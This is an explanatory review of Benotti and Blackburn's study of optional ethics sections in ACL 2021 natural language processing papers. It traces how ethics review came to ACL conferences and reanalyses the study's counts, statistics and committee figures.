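# Luciana Benotti and Patrick Blackburn on ethics sections in natural language processing papers

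## How ethics sections and ethics review came to NLP conferences

In *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, Benotti and Blackburn (2022) examined what researchers wrote when the ACL 2021 conference invited them to discuss the ethics of their own work. ACL is one of the largest conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the study and building of computer systems that handle human language. Benotti and Blackburn found 90 ethics sections, separate parts of a paper usually titled "Ethical considerations", among 572 long papers. They asked what the sections covered and whether they differed by research area, by country, and by whether the paper had gone through an ethics review. Authors could leave the section out, so the study shows what researchers did about ethics when the rules mostly left the choice to them.

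Luciana Benotti is an associate professor at the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba in Argentina. On her website, she describes her doctorate at the French institute INRIA, on how artificial agents interpret instructions, and her work as head of AI research at Fundación Vía Libre, which defends digital rights in Latin America. Patrick Blackburn is a philosopher and logician at Roskilde University in Denmark. The Rankless publication profile *Luciana Benotti* lists an earlier article the two wrote together, published in 2017, on predicting when people who receive instructions will ask for clarification.

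### From a code to a committee

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main scholarly body for NLP, and its annual conference is also called ACL. Its other large meetings include the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) and the conference of its North American chapter, NAACL. NLP researchers publish mainly at conferences, so a line in a call for papers reaches most of the field. Scientific reviewers report on the submissions, area chairs weigh the reports, and a few programme chairs decide which papers to accept. EMNLP 2020 sent 3,359 papers to reviewers and accepted 752.

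Concern about ethics had been growing for about a decade before it reached the review forms. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-chaired one of the first ethics committees, traces the history in *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process* (2024). She starts with a 2011 article by Karën Fort and colleagues on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and goes on to a first workshop on ethics in NLP in 2017. In one of the cases she describes, the organisers of a 2020 research competition invited teams to predict intellectual ability and personality from text; after protests they changed the title but went ahead. In another, a 2019 conference paper presented a system that predicts prison terms from prosecutors' accusations, using published records of China's Supreme People's Court. Critics replied that perhaps nobody should use an algorithm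 for such decisions, and other researchers then defended academic freedom against what they called a "threat of moralism".

Universities already had a safeguard in the institutional review board (IRB), an American term for a body that approves research on people before it starts. Bender doubts that IRBs could adequately safeguard NLP research, because the people a language system affects often do not count as "human subjects", much of the research happens outside federally funded universities, and researchers inside them often skip the review.

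In March 2020, ACL adopted the 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) almost unchanged, replacing "ACM member" with "ACL member". EMNLP 2020 was the first ACL conference to cite the code in its call for papers, according to the ethics chairs of NAACL 2021. Confident Conference's *EMNLP 2020* (2020), a conference listing, dates the new policy to 10 March. In ACL's *Call for Papers* for EMNLP 2020, the organisers asked authors whose work might raise ethical issues to discuss them explicitly, but offered no extra pages for the discussion. They also reserved the right to reject papers whose authors had broken the code or had dealt inadequately with legitimate concerns. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, went further that year. Its call, quoted by Ofer in a post on the forum LessWrong, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their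 work, good and bad.

Benotti and Blackburn call NAACL 2021 the first ACL conference with an ethics advisory committee, but EMNLP 2020 already had one. ACL's table *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* lists Karën Fort and Dirk Hovy as the EMNLP committee's chairs. In their preface to the proceedings, ACL's *2020 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2020), the programme chairs call the committee a "first" and name six more members. In ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021), the organisers agree.

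The review was improvised. The organisers called in the committee when reviewing was finished or nearly finished, and gave it 15 papers to judge, on matters from possible misuse to suspected plagiarism. The committee recommended rejecting six and accepting eight on condition that the authors made specified changes before publication, which left one paper with no demands on it. These figures come from Fort's personal files and cover only papers that someone had flagged as possible problems, so they don't show how common such problems were among the other submissions. The authors had no chance to respond to the committee. The programme chairs regretted this and advised later conferences to allow time for it.

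The slip does not affect Benotti and Blackburn's counts, which come from ACL 2021 and ACL 2022. It is also understandable, because NAACL 2021 was the first of these conferences to plan its ethics review in advance. Fort and Bender, the ethics chairs, started work in September 2020 and recruited 38 reviewers. They published guidance a month before the submission deadline, and the programme chairs gave authors extra space for an optional ethics section. The review was meant mainly to teach, and the committee's chairs thought a punitive process would be counter-productive. The committee reviewed even papers that were heading for rejection on scientific grounds, so that their authors would get advice too.

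Church and Kordoni (2021), in *Emerging trends*, feared that the new ethics reviews could intimidate authors, and wanted more checks and balances, due process and transparency. NAACL's own programme chairs, Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), pointed out in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* that an IRB may spend weeks or months on a single study before it begins, while conference volunteers have a few weeks to review many studies that are already finished. In some cases the ethics reviewers had objected to research that an IRB had approved. The ethics chairs replied that an IRB decides whether research should go ahead, while they were judging whether a conference should publish it. The programme chairs thought this was essentially the same question.

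The programme chairs seem right about time and rigour. But their remedy depends on review boards, which some authors do not have (the chairs suggested a standing ACL board for such cases). If Bender is right, it also depends on a notion of human subjects that excludes many of the people a language system affects.

### One paper's way through ACL 2021

ACL 2021 adopted most of NAACL's guidance. The procedure is easiest to follow through an imagined paper, in which a team has built software that reads online forum posts and estimates which writers are depressed. The team collected the posts itself and paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to label them.

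ACL allowed long papers eight pages of content, plus extra space for an ethics section. In ACL's *Ethics FAQ*, the organisers suggested that authors presenting a new dataset explain how they respected privacy and decided on fair pay. For an application, they suggested considering who benefits, who might be harmed when the system works and when it fails, how someone could misuse it, and whether the harm would fall mostly on people who are already marginalised. The section could be as short as a few sentences. Our team writes two sentences, saying that a university board approved the study and that the workers earned a fair wage. Benotti and Blackburn call a section like this, which doesn't discuss benefits or harms, a disclaimer.

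The scientific reviewers read the paper using ACL's *Ethics Review Questions*. One question is whether the authors address possible harms when the technology gives incorrect results. A reviewer notices that they do not, and that an employer who trusted a false result might treat a healthy person as ill. She flags the paper for ethics review and writes down her reason. An area chair could also have flagged it.

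The paper now goes to ethics review, which the conference's Ethics Advisory Committee conducts separately from the scientific review. According to the committee's report on the conference, ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021), its chairs first sorted the flagged papers and set aside those that reviewers had flagged for no ethical reason. Papers with only familiar, fixable problems got one ethics reviewer, and the chairs had stock paragraphs ready on issues such as crowdworkers' pay. Harder cases got two ethics reviewers, and a paper on a tool that guesses at strangers' mental health would probably have been one of them.

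The ethics reviews were due on 15 April, but authors had to respond to reviews by 31 March, so our team could not use its response to answer the ethics reviewers. The EMNLP 2020 programme chairs had regretted the same gap.

To save work, the committee made decisions only on papers about to be accepted on scientific grounds, either for the main conference or for Findings, a companion publication for sound papers that miss the main programme. It could recommend accepting a paper as it stood, accepting it conditionally, or rejecting it on ethical grounds. The programme chairs made the final decisions. Benotti and Blackburn list the options as acceptance, acceptance with minor changes and conditional acceptance, leaving out rejection. The committee rejected no papers, though it reported that several it would have rejected had already failed the scientific review.

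On 5 May the team learns that ACL has accepted its paper conditionally. An ethics meta-review below the scientific reviews lists the changes it has to make. Hakkani-Tur and colleagues reproduce a similar notice from NAACL, which required the authors to discuss how their technology might fail, whom the failures would harm, whether marginalised groups were more likely to encounter them, and what malicious uses regulators should know about. The team may write to the committee for help. ACL's *Acceptance Decision* sets a deadline of 1 June for uploading the final version and a short document explaining the changes. The committee's chairs check the paper against this document, and by 7 June the programme chairs either lift the condition or reject the paper. At NAACL, one of seven conditionally accepted papers was eventually rejected.

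ACL kept both the explanatory document and the conditional status private, and neither appears in the published paper. Readers of the proceedings find a careful discussion of false diagnoses and cannot tell that the team's first attempt was two sentences long. Some of the 90 sections that Benotti and Blackburn read very probably went through the same process.

### What authors had to do, then and now

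Under the ACL 2021 call, which Benotti and Blackburn quote, the ethics section was "not mandatory", but authors who worked with sensitive data or on sensitive tasks might "receive a conditional acceptance recommendation" if they did not discuss the issues sufficiently. The organisers were sterner in ACL's FAQ, where they "strongly encourage" authors to use the extra space, advise anyone in doubt to include a section, and warn that papers that raise ethical issues without discussing them are likely to be rejected. They also accept a discussion elsewhere in the paper. ACL therefore expected sensitive work to include a discussion of the issues, but did not require a section with that title. A count of ethics sections will miss authors who dealt with the matter elsewhere, such as in their description of the data.

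Until then, each conference had appointed its own ethics chairs and worked out its own procedure. On 6 October 2021, ACL established a nine-member standing Ethics Committee to keep the guidelines consistent from one conference to the next. The committee told the ACL executive in ACL's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022) that it advises organisers and does not review papers itself.

Benotti was one of the nine. She had also reviewed for both of the 2021 committees, and is listed in NAACL's *Ethics Committee* and ACL's *Ethics Reviewers*. She was therefore studying a process she had taken part in, which presumably made her alert to authors' complaints and perhaps also gave her some reason to hope that ethics review does good. She and Blackburn thank the committee in their acknowledgements but do not mention that she sat on it.

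ACL's main conferences have since moved their reviewing to a shared system, ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Authors submit a paper to ARR and, once they have the reviews, commit it to a particular conference. In December 2021 ARR began to require the Responsible NLP Checklist, which replaced separate ethics and reproducibility checklists that it had only encouraged authors to complete. The checklist now covers limitations, risks, data, experiments, human participants and the authors' use of AI.

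Under the 2026 ACL Rolling Review call for papers, authors must complete this checklist, and incomplete or misleading answers can lead to desk rejection, which means rejection without a full review. They must also include a section on the limitations of their work, which was optional until the December 2023 cycle, and papers without one are desk-rejected. The ethics section is still optional and has no length limit. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain that reviewers flagged a substantial number of papers because a section was missing or the checklist was incomplete, and they remind reviewers that a missing ethics section is no reason for an ethics review.

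## What authors wrote in 90 ethics sections

The ethics section was also optional at ACL 2021, so Benotti and Blackburn first had to find the papers that included one. They automatically searched the 572 long papers in the proceedings for section titles such as "Ethical Considerations", "Ethical Concerns", "Social Impact" and "Broader impact statement", along with variations. The search found 90 papers, or 15.7%. Two annotators then read all 90 sections.

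The total of 572 is probably one too high. Xia, Li and Navigli (2021) count 571 accepted long papers in *ACL-IJCNLP 2021 Program Chair Report*. The ACL Anthology, the association's online archive, lists 572 in its notice *Now available* (2021), and its volume of short papers is also one item longer than the chairs' count. The extra item in each volume is probably the front matter. None of the results depend on this difference.

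Many papers fall outside the sample. According to the chairs' figures, authors submitted 2,327 long papers, and the main conference accepted 571 of them, about a quarter. Benotti and Blackburn did not look at the 339 other long papers that appeared in Findings or the 139 short papers that the main conference accepted. They also could not see the rejected papers, including several that the ethics committee would have turned down if the scientific reviewers had not done so first.

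Searching by title also misses authors who discussed ethics under another heading, so 15.7% understates how many discussed it at all. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) instead searched the Anthology for mentions of ethical approval. This method finds mentions under any heading, but they give little information about whom a technology might help or hurt.

### Three questions

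For each section, the annotators recorded whether the authors had mentioned an answer to three questions:

- **Benefits:** who gains if the technology works as intended?
- **Harms:** who might come to harm, and how, when the technology works or when it fails?
- **Vulnerable groups:** would any of these harms fall mostly on people who are already marginalised or otherwise vulnerable?

Suppose a team has built a system that summarises hospital notes for nurses starting a shift. The ethics section of its paper reads: "Our system could save nurses time. If it leaves out an allergy, a patient could receive the wrong drug. We paid our annotators more than the local minimum wage." The first sentence counts as a benefit and the second as a harm, while the third answers none of the questions. Whether the section mentions vulnerable groups is harder to decide. Someone annotating it might say yes because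 patients are ill, but the answer is probably no, because the team hasn't suggested that some people would suffer more than others. If the section also mentioned patients who speak too little English to notice the mistake, the answer would be yes.

Benotti and Blackburn did not judge the quality of the answers, so these three sentences get the same marks for benefits and harms as a page of careful analysis would. When the two annotators disagreed, they discussed the section until they agreed. Benotti and Blackburn list the small number of annotators as a limitation, but they don't report how often the annotators disagreed, which would have helped readers judge how clear the categories are.

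Benotti and Blackburn drew the questions from six points in the ethics FAQ for EMNLP 2022. They grouped failure, bias, misuse and data collection under harms, but kept vulnerable groups separate because that category seemed better defined to them than, for example, misuse. ACL had already published the same six points in its 2021 FAQ, so the study compares what authors wrote with guidance they had at the time.

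However, the organisers addressed those points to authors of applications. For new datasets, their advice covered fair pay, the sources' terms of use and IRB approval. They also asked authors whose experiments needed a lot of computing power to estimate the energy used. An author with a new dataset could follow all of this advice without answering any of Benotti and Blackburn's three questions.

### What the sections covered

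Benefits came up in 67 of the 90 sections (74%), harms in 47 (52%) and harms to vulnerable groups in 21 (23%). Eighteen sections (20%) addressed none of the three. Most of these were disclaimers, in which authors wrote that the work had no risks, that they had paid crowdworkers fairly or that an IRB had approved the research. Benotti and Blackburn stress that there is nothing wrong with a disclaimer. Some of the 18 may have been written only to provide what ACL asked of dataset authors.

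If the annotators counted every harm to a vulnerable group as a harm too, then 42 of the 90 sections covered both benefits and harms, five covered only harms, and 25, more than a quarter, covered only benefits. It is not very surprising that so many covered only benefits, since researchers have to argue for the value of their work anyway. About 8% of all 572 papers had a labelled section that mentioned a possible harm.

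Most of the sections were short. Benotti and Blackburn report a mean length of 33 lines, well under one column of a two-column page, and over a third of the sections had fewer than 19 lines. But they also report averages of 46 lines for the 48 sections in papers that went to ethics review and 26 lines for the other 42, which would make the overall mean about 37. At least one of the printed numbers must be wrong.

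Benotti and Blackburn also counted ethics sections in the ACL 2022 proceedings, which came out while they were writing, and found 141 in 604 long papers (23.3%). Chance alone would rarely produce a rise this large from 2021 (two-sided test, p ≈ .001). But they report only the number of sections for 2022, not their contents, so the extra ones could be thoughtful discussions of harm or one-line disclaimers. Two conferences are also too few to establish a trend. Benotti and Blackburn call their study a static picture of ACL 2021, say it is hard to know which patterns will last, and ask others to analyse later conferences.

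### Differences between countries

Benotti and Blackburn sorted the papers by the country that the first author reported, though they acknowledge that another author may have had more influence over the ethics section. In the table below, the second column of figures includes percentages of all long papers from that place. The percentages further right are shares of its ethics sections. The last column shows how many papers reviewers flagged for ethics review.

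| First author's country | Long papers | With ethics section | Benefits | Harms | Vulnerable groups | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 231 | 21 (9%) | 18 (86%) | 10 (48%) | 3 (14%) | 15 (71%) |
| USA | 168 | 42 (25%) | 28 (67%) | 21 (50%) | 9 (21%) | 24 (57%) |
| Europe | 104 | 17 (16%) | 13 (76%) | 13 (76%) | 6 (35%) | 7 (41%) |
| Elsewhere | 69 | 10 (14%) | 8 (80%) | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) | 2 (20%) |
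| All | 572 | 90 (16%) | 67 (74%) | 47 (52%) | 21 (23%) | 48 (53%) |

Papers from the USA had an ethics section almost three times as often as papers from China (25% against 9%). This is the clearest difference, but Benotti and Blackburn don't discuss it. With this many papers, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand tries.

They tested a different comparison, between papers from China and papers from Europe that had an ethics section. Reviewers had flagged 15 of the 21 from China and 7 of the 17 from Europe, a difference Benotti and Blackburn call statistically significant, with a p-value of .03144. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups did not differ, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below .05.

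The printed p-value matches a one-sided test on the rounded proportions, .71 and .41. A one-sided test counts only gaps in one direction, so it suits researchers who predicted that direction before looking at the data. Benotti and Blackburn mention no such prediction. The usual two-sided test on the actual counts gives about .06, and Fisher's exact test, which is safer with numbers this small, gives about .10. Neither result is significant at the usual .05 level.

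Benotti and Blackburn used the comparison to argue that more authors in the USA than in China seemed to have written an ethics section without a reviewer's prompting. A more direct check is to count the sections in papers that nobody flagged and divide by all the papers from that country or region. This gives 6 of 231 for China (3%), 18 of 168 for the USA (11%) and 10 of 104 for Europe (10%). China's share is significantly lower than the other two, which supports their point even though the published test does not.

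Authors in different countries may work on different subjects, which could explain the gap. A team trying to raise translation scores has less reason to write about ethics than one collecting patients' messages. Benotti and Blackburn break flagged papers down by research area, but not by area within each country, so we can't use their figures to separate the effect of subject from that of habit.

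They also write that the 231 papers from China make up 40% of submissions, but 40% is China's share of the accepted long papers. Xia and colleagues, who assign papers to countries by contact author, count 1,239 of all 3,350 submissions as coming from China, or 37%.

European authors mentioned harms as often as benefits, while authors in the USA and China mentioned benefits more often. But Benotti and Blackburn caution that there are only 17 European sections. If three of the 13 that mention harms had left them out, the share mentioning harms would fall from 76% to 59%. European sections mentioned harms more often than sections from the USA or China, but in a two-sided test the difference from each country falls just short of significance.

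American authors wrote ethics sections most often. Benotti and Blackburn noticed that a considerable proportion of those sections contained only a disclaimer, but they give no number. The table implies that between 21% and 33% of the American sections answered none of the questions, compared with 20% of all the sections. Only nine sections from outside the USA failed to mention benefits, so at least nine of the 18 that answered none of the questions came from the USA. At most 14 did, because the other 28 American sections mentioned benefits.

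The study cannot support finer comparisons than these. Benotti and Blackburn list the small numbers and simple statistics among its limitations, and point out that most of the world's countries are missing. Xia and colleagues report submissions from 57 countries and regions, 36 of which had a paper in the main conference. ACL did not accept the only paper submitted from Argentina, where Benotti works.

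### Four sections they admired

Benotti and Blackburn had often heard from colleagues that there was nothing serious to say in an ethics section. They quote four ethics sections from ACL 2021 papers as counterexamples.

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2021) studied how much text a language model needs in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. They found that models learn most of the grammatical and semantic features they tested from 10 to 100 million words, but need far more text to acquire common sense and the other skills that practical tasks require. In their ethics section, they connect this finding to the environmental impact of training very large models and to scientists who cannot afford to take part in the research. They argue that the field could train models more cheaply if it understood why so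 much text helps.

The passage is strong because its ethical points come directly from the experiment and could not be reused in another paper. Benotti and Blackburn present it as a critical evaluation of both benefits and harms. That seems slightly generous, because the harms in the passage they quote all come from large-scale training by other people. In it, Zhang and colleagues argue only for the benefits of their own work.

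Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues took on the harder job of criticizing their own project. They had found many flaws in the datasets that researchers use to test language models for stereotypes. In their ethics section, they observe that people tend to assume fairness research is good in itself, and so seldom ask what harm it could do. They then name two specific, plausible risks of their own paper. It might discourage the kind of work they want to see more of, and it might deter practitioners from testing their models with the existing datasets.

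Benotti and Blackburn chose *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021) as an example because Siyang Liu and colleagues describe the benefits of their work without overselling them. The team collected 1,053 conversations in which one crowdworker described a personal problem and another tried to help, and used them to train chatbots. They call the result "a cautious, yet concrete, step" towards systems that can give modest support, and say that much more work is needed to decide how much support a machine should offer.

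Benotti and Blackburn leave out the beginning of the section, where Liu and colleagues are more direct about the danger. Liu and colleagues write that some kinds of support may be too risky for a system to give, and that they removed "clear oversteps" from their design. The section ends with the crowdworkers' pay and IRB approval. Those facts alone would have made it a disclaimer, but they follow a discussion of what the system should not do.

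Even so, Liu and colleagues don't say who might be harmed or how. Ongoing depression was the most common problem in their conversations, at 29%, but the section doesn't mention people with depression. It is a good example of how to be modest about benefits, but a weaker example of how to answer the question about vulnerable groups.

The last example is meant for researchers who say their work is purely theoretical and raises no ethical issues. In *Syntax-augmented Multilingual BERT for Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021), Ahmad and colleagues added information about grammar to a multilingual language model to help it learn a task from English examples and perform it better in other languages. Under the heading "Broader Impact", they explain that a few languages have plenty of labelled data while many have little or none. One negative aspect they list is that they cannot explain why some languages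 gain more from the method than others.

This frank admission links a technical result to the speakers of particular languages. It isn't quite a reply to the theorists, though, because the paper is experimental. Ahmad and colleagues tested the model on eight benchmarks in 17 languages, and scores for two languages fell slightly on one benchmark.

Ahmad and colleagues also left Thai and Swahili out of their tests, citing them as examples of languages that their grammar software may not support. For speakers of those languages, this is a more concrete drawback than an unexplained difference in gains. They mention it in "Limitations and Challenges", about a page before "Broader Impact", so annotators who read only the ethics sections would not have seen it.

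## What ethics review appears to change

Scientific reviewers had flagged 48 of the 90 papers with an ethics section for ethics review. Benotti and Blackburn compared the sections in papers that had gone through the review with the others:

| Ethics sections | Reviewed papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 46 lines | 26 lines |
| Mention benefits | 78% | 72% |
| Mention harms | 69% | 43% |
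| Mention harms to vulnerable groups | 38% | 12% |

Papers that had gone through ethics review were much more likely than unreviewed papers to mention who might be harmed, and about three times as likely to mention a vulnerable group. The two groups differed little in their mention of benefits, which Benotti and Blackburn attribute to researchers already having a motive to write about them.

Benotti and Blackburn doubt that forcing authors to add an ethics section is useful, but they think ethics review may be helping researchers think more deeply about what they write there. They later put this more firmly, listing among their findings that review "can be an educative process".

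### The size of the reviewed group

Like the mean lengths, the percentages do not fit a reviewed group of 48 papers. For harms, 69% of 48 is 33 papers and 43% of the other 42 is 18, which makes 51, but the printed total is 47. For benefits, 37 of 48 papers would be 77% and 38 would be 79%, so no whole number of papers rounds to 78%.

We can estimate a number of reviewed papers that does fit from the printed lengths. If *n* papers went through review, the overall mean of 33 lines requires 46*n* + 26(90 − *n*) = 33 × 90, so *n* is about 32. Benefits would then be mentioned in 25 of the 32 reviewed papers' sections and 42 of the other 58, which matches both the percentages and the total of 67. For harms, the counts would be 22 and 25, which also match the percentages and add up to 47.

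The figures for vulnerable groups do not fit this solution. A reviewed group of 32 would give 19 sections in total and one of 48 would give 23, but the printed total is 21, which only a reviewed group of 39 or 40 would produce.

Benotti and Blackburn don't explain the mismatch. Perhaps some of the flagged papers never had a full ethics review. In the text they write that 48 papers went through one, but in the table caption they describe the same 48 as papers that at least one reviewer had marked as needing one. In its report to ACL, the ethics committee counted about 247 referred papers and set aside 50 of them as errors. At that rate about ten of the 48 would drop out, leaving 38, which is close to 39 or 40 but well above 32, so this is at best a partial explanation.

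The main result holds whether the reviewed group contained 32 papers or 48. Benotti and Blackburn did not test these differences for significance, but a two-sided test on harms gives a p-value of about .02 for 32 papers and about .01 for 48. For vulnerable groups, the p-value is about .005 with either size. The reviewed papers very probably did discuss harms more often, but it is harder to determine why.

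### Reasons for the difference

Reviewers flagged the papers that worried them, not a random sample. A reviewer is far more likely to flag a paper on detecting depression from forum posts than one on making a grammar checker faster. The depression paper's authors also have far more to write about harm and vulnerable people, whether or not anyone reviews their ethics. Some of the difference must therefore come from subject matter, which Benotti and Blackburn did not adjust for.

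Benotti and Blackburn also raise the possibility that conditional acceptance obliged some authors to add text. Only a few such authors could account for the difference. If the reviewed papers had mentioned harms only as often as the others, about 14 of 32 would have done so instead of 22. That is a gap of eight papers, or about 12 if there were 48 reviewed papers, and the numbers for vulnerable groups are almost the same.

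The committee recommended conditional acceptance for 28 papers. Benotti and Blackburn compare this number with their 48 papers and conclude that ACL conditionally accepted most of the papers that went through ethics review. That does not follow, because the two numbers cover different sets of papers. The 48 are all long papers from the main conference, while the 28 could include short papers and Findings papers, as Xia and colleagues explain. If the conditions fell evenly across everything ACL accepted, about 13 of the 28 would be long papers in the main conference. So conditional acceptance was probably not the usual outcome for the papers in the study, but 13 would still be enough to produce the whole gap.

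However, some conditions would not have changed the study's counts. NAACL's programme chairs report in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* that most of their conditions were requests to clarify how authors had handled human subjects, IRB protocols and websites' terms of service. An author who added only these clarifications would have answered none of Benotti and Blackburn's three questions. The ACL 2021 committee's stock paragraphs covered similar topics, including crowdworkers' pay, privacy and copyright. But they also covered dual use, the possibility that someone could use a useful technology to do harm, and a sentence about that would count as a harm in the study.

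Authors also received advice they were free to ignore. According to Xia and colleagues, the committee's chairs wrote a meta-review recommending changes for every flagged paper that the programme chairs meant to accept, whether or not acceptance was conditional. If authors who faced no condition added a thoughtful passage on harms anyway, that would be much better evidence that the review had educated them. The published comparison does not separate these authors from those who had to comply.

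It also leaves out flagged papers that had no ethics section. Their authors may have responded to the review elsewhere in the paper, or not at all. There were probably few such papers. Of the 247 flagged submissions, 48 (19%) became long papers in the main conference with an ethics section, whereas only 17% of all submissions became long papers there, with or without one. Unless flagged papers were accepted at an unusually high rate, nearly all of the accepted ones must have had an ethics section, perhaps because the ethics reviewers asked for one.

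A fairer test would compare each paper's submitted draft with its published version. Both would have the same subject, so any added discussion of harm would have to come from something that happened between submission and publication. This would still only show that authors had revised a text. Finding out whether they had learned anything would require checking whether they discussed harms in their next paper before a reviewer asked.

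For now, subject matter and compulsion could together explain the entire difference. Education may well have contributed too, but we can't tell from the study how much.

### Which research areas reviewers flagged

Conferences sort submissions into tracks by research area. Benotti and Blackburn report that Resources and Evaluation, the track for datasets and tests, had the largest share of the flagged papers (14.6%), followed by Computational Social Science and Information Extraction (10.4% each). They conclude that, contrary to the usual assumption, NLP Applications does not seem to have more potential for ethical conflict.

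These are shares of only 48 papers, so 14.6% is seven papers and 10.4% is five. They also take no account of how large each track was. Xia and colleagues list the number of papers the main conference accepted in each track, which allows a rough correction:

| Track | Accepted papers | Flagged papers in the study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational Social Science | 21 | 5 | 24% |
| Resources and Evaluation | 41 | 7 | 17% |
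| Information Extraction | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| NLP Applications | 41 | 4 at most | 10% at most |
| All tracks | 710 | 48 | 7% |

The correction for track size is rough because the accepted papers include short ones, which the study left out. Even so, it moves Computational Social Science, where researchers often study what people post online, well ahead of the other tracks. Information Extraction, in which systems pull facts out of text, is close to average after the correction and looked prominent mainly because it was a big track.

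NLP Applications must have had fewer than five flagged papers, or it would have tied for second place. With three or four, it would be slightly above average. The ACL 2021 committee, which saw all the flagged submissions, not just the accepted ones, named NLP Applications, language resources, computational social science and text generation in its report to ACL as the four areas with "outsized exposure" to ethical and privacy concerns. The committee based its view on about five times as many papers, so the usual assumption probably still holds.

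### What the organisers wanted review to do

Whether ethics review works depends on what it is supposed to achieve, and the people who ran it in 2021 disagreed about that.

The ethics chairs of NAACL 2021 mainly wanted to teach authors and reviewers, who needed practice because NLP researchers had only recently begun to pay wide attention to ethical questions. The chairs also thought it made no sense to treat papers as wholly ethical or unethical, and they believed no workable process could catch every bad one. They hoped that ordinary reviewers would eventually consider a paper's effects on society as routinely as its methods or clarity.

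The chairs recognised that teaching at this stage has limits. If researchers have already violated people's privacy to collect data, nothing they write in an ethics section can put that right, so the chairs urged authors to think about ethics at the start of a project.

The programme chairs of the same conference proposed a more radical response to the same problem. They argued in NAACL's published comments that ethics review should happen before submission as far as possible, because an IRB can question a study while its designers can still change it. They felt they lacked the expertise to judge whether authors had complied with websites' terms of service, and wanted to leave that to universities' legal departments. If an author's institution had approved a study on both counts, they thought the conference should accept that as sufficient. For other authors, they suggested a standing ACL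 board that would review studies on request.

An IRB's approval is a weak guarantee in an international field, though. In *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, a guide for ACL's conferences, Li and Ducel's examples of bad ethics reviews include one that objects to a paper's lack of documented IRB approval, and they point out that such approval is not universally required. A standing board could help authors where IRB approval isn't required, but it would need far more time per study than a conference committee has. The ACL 2021 committee handled nearly 200 papers in about a month.

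That committee took a third view, telling ACL that reviewers should treat ethical issues as flaws of method, as relevant to a paper's validity as an error in a proof. Papers that raise ethical concerns need reviewers who can assess those concerns, just as papers with proofs need reviewers who can check the proofs. The committee also saw its role as educational, but it wanted ordinary reviewers and area chairs to reject papers on ethical grounds without waiting for a special committee.

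During reviewing, an area chair rejected a paper for ethical reasons, and the programme chairs asked the committee for its opinion. According to the remarks in ACL's table of committee figures, the committee deferred to the area chair because it did not want to set a precedent that only an ethics review could lead to such a rejection.

The comparison with a faulty proof works well for some problems. Researchers who infer people's gender from their names, for example, treat people carelessly and produce unreliable data. The comparison works less well when the harm comes from a system that works as intended. Li and Ducel give the example of an ethics review of a system that could "out" LGBTQIA people. A more accurate version would wrongly identify fewer people but expose more of those who had chosen not to tell anyone. Better methods would not solve this, and an expert on methods might see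 nothing wrong.

Benotti and Blackburn's comparison is most relevant to the goal of teaching, since authors who have learned to think about harm might write about it. It could not show the benefit the programme chairs had in mind, because a team that changed its experiment on an IRB's advice might have less harm left to discuss and therefore score lower.

### Committee figures since 2021

The Ethics Committee has since begun to collect figures from one conference to the next, and lists the resulting table among its recent work in ACL's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026). These are the entries since 2021 that contain numbers:

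| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Conditional acceptance | Rejection on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2021 | 280 | 76 | 145 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | – |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

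Each conference's ethics chairs enter their own figures in ACL's table, and they have evidently not all counted the same things. The EMNLP 2021 chairs entered almost twice as many conditional acceptances as reviews. NAACL's figures of 15 and 4 are for recommendations, and the programme chairs accepted only seven papers conditionally. The EMNLP 2023 chairs entered two rejections but noted that in the end no paper was rejected for ethical reasons. The chair for EACL 2026, the conference of ACL's European chapter, was not entirely sure that the number of conditional acceptances was zero. Several conferences, including ACL 2022 and ACL 2023, have no figures.

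The table therefore doesn't reliably show whether NLP papers have become more or less ethical. ACL 2025 had the most rejections in the table, with ten, but this could reflect worse papers, stricter reviewers or a different way of counting. The chairs also recorded 24 papers with no real issues and 68 with minor ones. If none of these categories overlap, they account for 138 of the 154 reviewed papers and leave 16 unexplained.

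At ACL 2021, the committee gave some kind of ethics review to 79% of the flagged papers. The figure was 14% at ACL 2024 and 20% at EMNLP 2024, where Benotti was one of the ethics chairs.

Unjustified flags explain much of this. In February 2024, Alikhani and Prabhakaran, the ethics chairs of ARR, complained that in a "huge majority" of cases reviewers flagged a paper but left the reason blank or entered something like "None" or "No ethical concerns". Other reviewers flagged papers only because they lacked an ethics section.

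Reviewers also flagged papers for their topic alone. Alikhani and Prabhakaran list five things that do not justify a full ethics review by themselves: using data, employing human annotators, studying a sensitive topic, working in a high-stakes field such as medicine, and writing about ethics. They want reviewers to look for a specific danger. For example, a dataset of misinformation does not automatically need an ethics review, but one that required annotators to read traumatic material might. They recommend that reviewers raise simple problems with copyright or consent in the ordinary review.

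According to Li and Ducel, the chairs now screen each flag by checking the reviewer's reason, and the abstract or paper if in doubt. They send on only the papers that need a closer look. About 4% of submissions have received a full ethics review in the past. For ACL 2025, ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set a 48-hour target for this screening and called for two ethics reviewers per paper where possible.

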